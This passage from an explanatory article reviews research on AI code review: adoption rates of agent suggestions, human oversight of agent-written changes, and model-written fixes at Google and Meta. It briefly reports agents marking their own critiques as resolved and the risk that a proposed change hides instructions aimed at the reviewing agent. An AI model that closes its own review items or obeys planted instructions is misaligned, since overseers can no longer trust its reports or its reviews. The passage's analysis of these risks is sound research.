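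*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure and found a much lower figure. It drew on 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, covering 2022 to November 2025, and examined suggestions containing code that the programmer could apply directly. A suggestion counted as adopted if a later edit made the line more like the suggested code than the original, and if that edit remained in the version the project accepted. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

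However, the agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so the two rates imply about 14,500 adopted suggestions from each. Among the suggestions that Zhong and colleagues classed as fixing defects, about 5,500 from agents were adopted, compared with about 330 from people. But people included code in only 21% of the conversations they started, while agents did so in 57%. People may describe most defects in words alone and write out a fix mainly when it is short and obvious, which would raise their adoption rate.

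The gap narrows when we count any related edit that survived, whether or not it used suggested code. Human reviews of human-written code led to such an edit 47.6% of the time. When agents reviewed human-written code, 24.5% of conversations led to one straight after the agent's comments. OpenAI reports a higher figure, 53%, for human-written changes, but its reviewer makes comments sparingly, and the company doesn't say that the edits had to survive. The open-source figure of 24.5% also combines 16 different review tools.

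Zhong and colleagues examined 383 agent suggestions that received a reply but weren't adopted, to find out why programmers rejected them. In 28.7% of cases the suggested code was wrong. In 24.0% the programmer fixed the problem another way, so the critique may have been useful even though the code wasn't. Another 16.4% of the suggestions were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled. These proportions may not hold for rejected suggestions that received no reply, and about 85% of the conversations that agents started ended without one.

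Cynthia and colleagues found that programmers often rejected comments for reasons that weren't visible in the code. In 470 replies to unresolved comments, programmers defended a deliberate design decision 112 times and said the agent was wrong 67 times. In 114 cases, the programmer had accepted the comment but left the discussion open.

### Who reviews model-written changes?

Many changes written by agents appear to receive no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such changes on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by agents for 23%, and some human participation for 16%.

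These figures partly reflect which projects use agents. When Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent-written and 5,574 human-written changes from the same projects, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But among changes that received any review, 25% of the human-written ones were reviewed only by people, compared with 8% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

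The researchers sorted comments with fixed text patterns, which agreed with their own labels in 96.5% of 800 cases. But their category for human review included detailed criticism and a brief "looks good to me", so they can't tell how carefully anyone read the code. They also counted a silent approval as no review and didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging trend in another set of GitHub projects. Among agent-written changes that projects accepted, the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. However, for 40% of the agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the agent to write it. Whether agent-written changes receive more or less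 independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

### A person writes the comment and a model writes the fix

Google and Meta have both built systems in which the reviewer writes only a critique and a model turns it into revised code. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) reports that code authors at Google addressed 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying an edit the model suggested. Frömmgen and colleagues also found that the time code authors spend on comments grows almost in proportion to the number of comments, so they expect the system to save hundreds of thousands of engineer hours a year.

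Google first generated suggested edits after the reviewer had sent the comments, then began showing them to the reviewer during the review. According to Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML*, the share of comments that code authors addressed with a suggested edit doubled between the test version and the full launch, after several changes to the system.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, compared GPT-4o with two versions of Llama trained on the company's code and on pairs of review comments and human fixes. One version was trained on 2,900 pairs and the other on 64,000. The offline test used 206 other pairs, and a fix passed only if it produced exactly the same file as the human fix. In live use, a classifier first selected the comments that called for a code change. Code authors normally saw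 a fix only if it passed automatic checks, although a reviewer could also approve one.

| Model | Exact match offline (%) | Applied, as a share of comments calling for a change (%) | Applied, as a share of fixes shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama, smaller training set | 63.1 | 16.1 | 27.6 |
| Llama, larger training set | 68.0 | 19.75 | 28.7 |

Code authors applied the best model's fix for only about a fifth of the comments, although the model matched the human fix exactly in more than two thirds of the offline examples. The offline test was easier in one respect, because senior engineers chose examples with clear comments and accurate fixes. The live figures also exclude some uses, such as when a code author pasted in a fix and then reworked it. The comparison between models is less reliable than a randomised trial, because Meta introduced the two Llama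 versions to everyone in different months.

Meta's 19.75% and Google's 7.5% aren't comparable either, because Google's figure covers all comments, including questions and general remarks, while Meta's covers only those its classifier labeled as needing a code change.

Maddila and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how the fixes affected reviewers. In the first version, reviewers saw the model's fix below their own comment. They spent 6.7% longer looking at each change, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers told the team that they felt obliged to check the fix before approving the change.

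In a second trial, Meta hid the fix from reviewers unless they chose to open it. Review time no longer increased significantly, and authors applied the fixes at about the same rate. Hiding the fix makes the author responsible for checking it, which seems sensible because the author usually knows the code best. But the researchers didn't measure how much time the fixes saved authors.

### An accepted comment can be wrong, and a closed one unrepaired

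An edit made in response to a critique doesn't prove that the flaw was real. An author may make a harmless but unnecessary change because it is quicker than arguing or the critique sounds convincing. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised but didn't find more of the planted flaws. A rejection doesn't prove that a comment was wrong either, as Trębacz's hour of checking illustrates.

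It is also hard to tell whether an edit repaired the flaw. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that reads a quantity and should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The code's author then makes four revisions.

| Revision | Has the line changed? | Does the function reject −3? | Is the flaw gone? |
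|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reformats the line | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Rejects negative numbers | Yes | Yes | No, it accepts zero |
| 3. Moves the check to another function, which also rejects zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Changes that other function | Yes | Yes | No, it accepts zero again |

A tool that checks only whether a line changed would record a repair after the first revision. One that tests only the reviewer's example would record it after the second, and neither would detect that the flaw returned in the fourth. A critique with a concrete input is easy to confirm, but a revision can pass on that input without fixing the whole problem.

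Alenezi tested these methods on 441 artificial revision histories based on 12 kinds of flaw. A rule that treated a changed line as a repair marked flaws as fixed in 73% of cases where they were still present. Rerunning one test based on the reviewer's example reduced this to 36%, and running three tests written from the comment reduced it to 13%. Testing that stopped as soon as the code passed never detected a flaw that came back.

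Running every test after every revision can take a long time. Alenezi's method records which parts of the program each test used and reruns the tests only when one of those parts changes. It gave the same results as running every test each time, with 34% fewer test runs. On these tiny programs, keeping the records took longer than running the skipped tests would have, so the method would save time only with slower tests.

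The error rates don't show how often this happens in real projects, because Alenezi designed the histories to include partial repairs and returning flaws. Still, the example shows that the measures can be wrong in both directions. An AI agent that saw only the comments and the original code also wrote its own tests. Their results differed from those of Alenezi's tests about 7% of the time, mostly where a comment was unclear. One comment, for example, didn't make clear whether a function could change a list that belonged to the caller. A vague critique can therefore leave people unable to agree on whether the problem is fixed.

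The resolution rates in Cynthia and colleagues' study are especially hard to interpret because they count closed discussions, and the agents themselves had closed about 4% of those. Alenezi notes that Copilot can now resolve comments automatically, by a method GitHub hasn't published. If a critic marks its own critiques as resolved, its resolution rate is even weaker evidence that the code improved.

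### Should people still have to review code?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that projects should stop requiring human review for most changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus thinks agents can now find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team at lower cost. Monperrus considers the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it, a dead end. As agents write faster, the Monperrus argument goes, the review queue grows until reviewers approve code because it looks right and the tests pass.

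Instead, an independent agent would review each change and call in a person when it was uncertain or the change was risky. Monperrus would keep human review for major design decisions, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception could cover many changes. Many of the programmers in Cynthia and colleagues' study rejected comments because the agent didn't know about a project-specific constraint or decision.

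The paper's evidence against human review is stronger than its evidence for agents. In experiments, people confidently approved faulty code, which supports the paper's doubts about human reviewers. But the paper presents no new experiment, and its main evidence of agents' ability is that they resolve over 80% of the issues on SWE-bench, which measures writing code more than reviewing it. In Shen and colleagues' tests of current reviewers, even the best setting accepted almost half of the patches labelled wrong, although some of those labels were doubtful.

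Monperrus acknowledges that a model reviewing code may miss the same flaws it tends to introduce when writing code. To address this, Monperrus proposes requiring several different agents to agree, training them to admit uncertainty and using specialised models for security. But if the agents share blind spots, none of them will call in a person. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside a proposed change, and Monperrus says there is no complete defence against this.

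Trębacz and colleagues want automated review to be one safeguard among several. They warn that teams may treat the absence of comments as a guarantee that the code is correct, and in the talk Trębacz says some people at OpenAI have already begun to do this. The company monitors how many issues still get through and doesn't yet consider this a major problem. A longer-term worry is that people will produce so much code that they stop understanding it, leaving more room for subtle failures.

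Agarwal and colleagues describe how this could become a vicious circle. They used language models to help analyse 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, then built a theory of how AI affects review. In their theory, when agents produce more code than reviewers can handle, the reviewers read less carefully. They then learn less about the program, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. One practitioner wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". The theory is untested, and its sources include companies that sell review tools, but it describes a harm that would not show up in counts of bugs and accepted comments.

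Monperrus agrees that teams would lose some informal learning, and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring. Many practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sources also favour reserving human review for important changes, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much code is routine enough for agents to approve alone. A company could test this by randomly assigning low-risk changes to review by agents alone or by agents and a person. It would need to count the bugs that appear later and measure how long the team takes to fix them, since a team that no longer understands its code should take longer.
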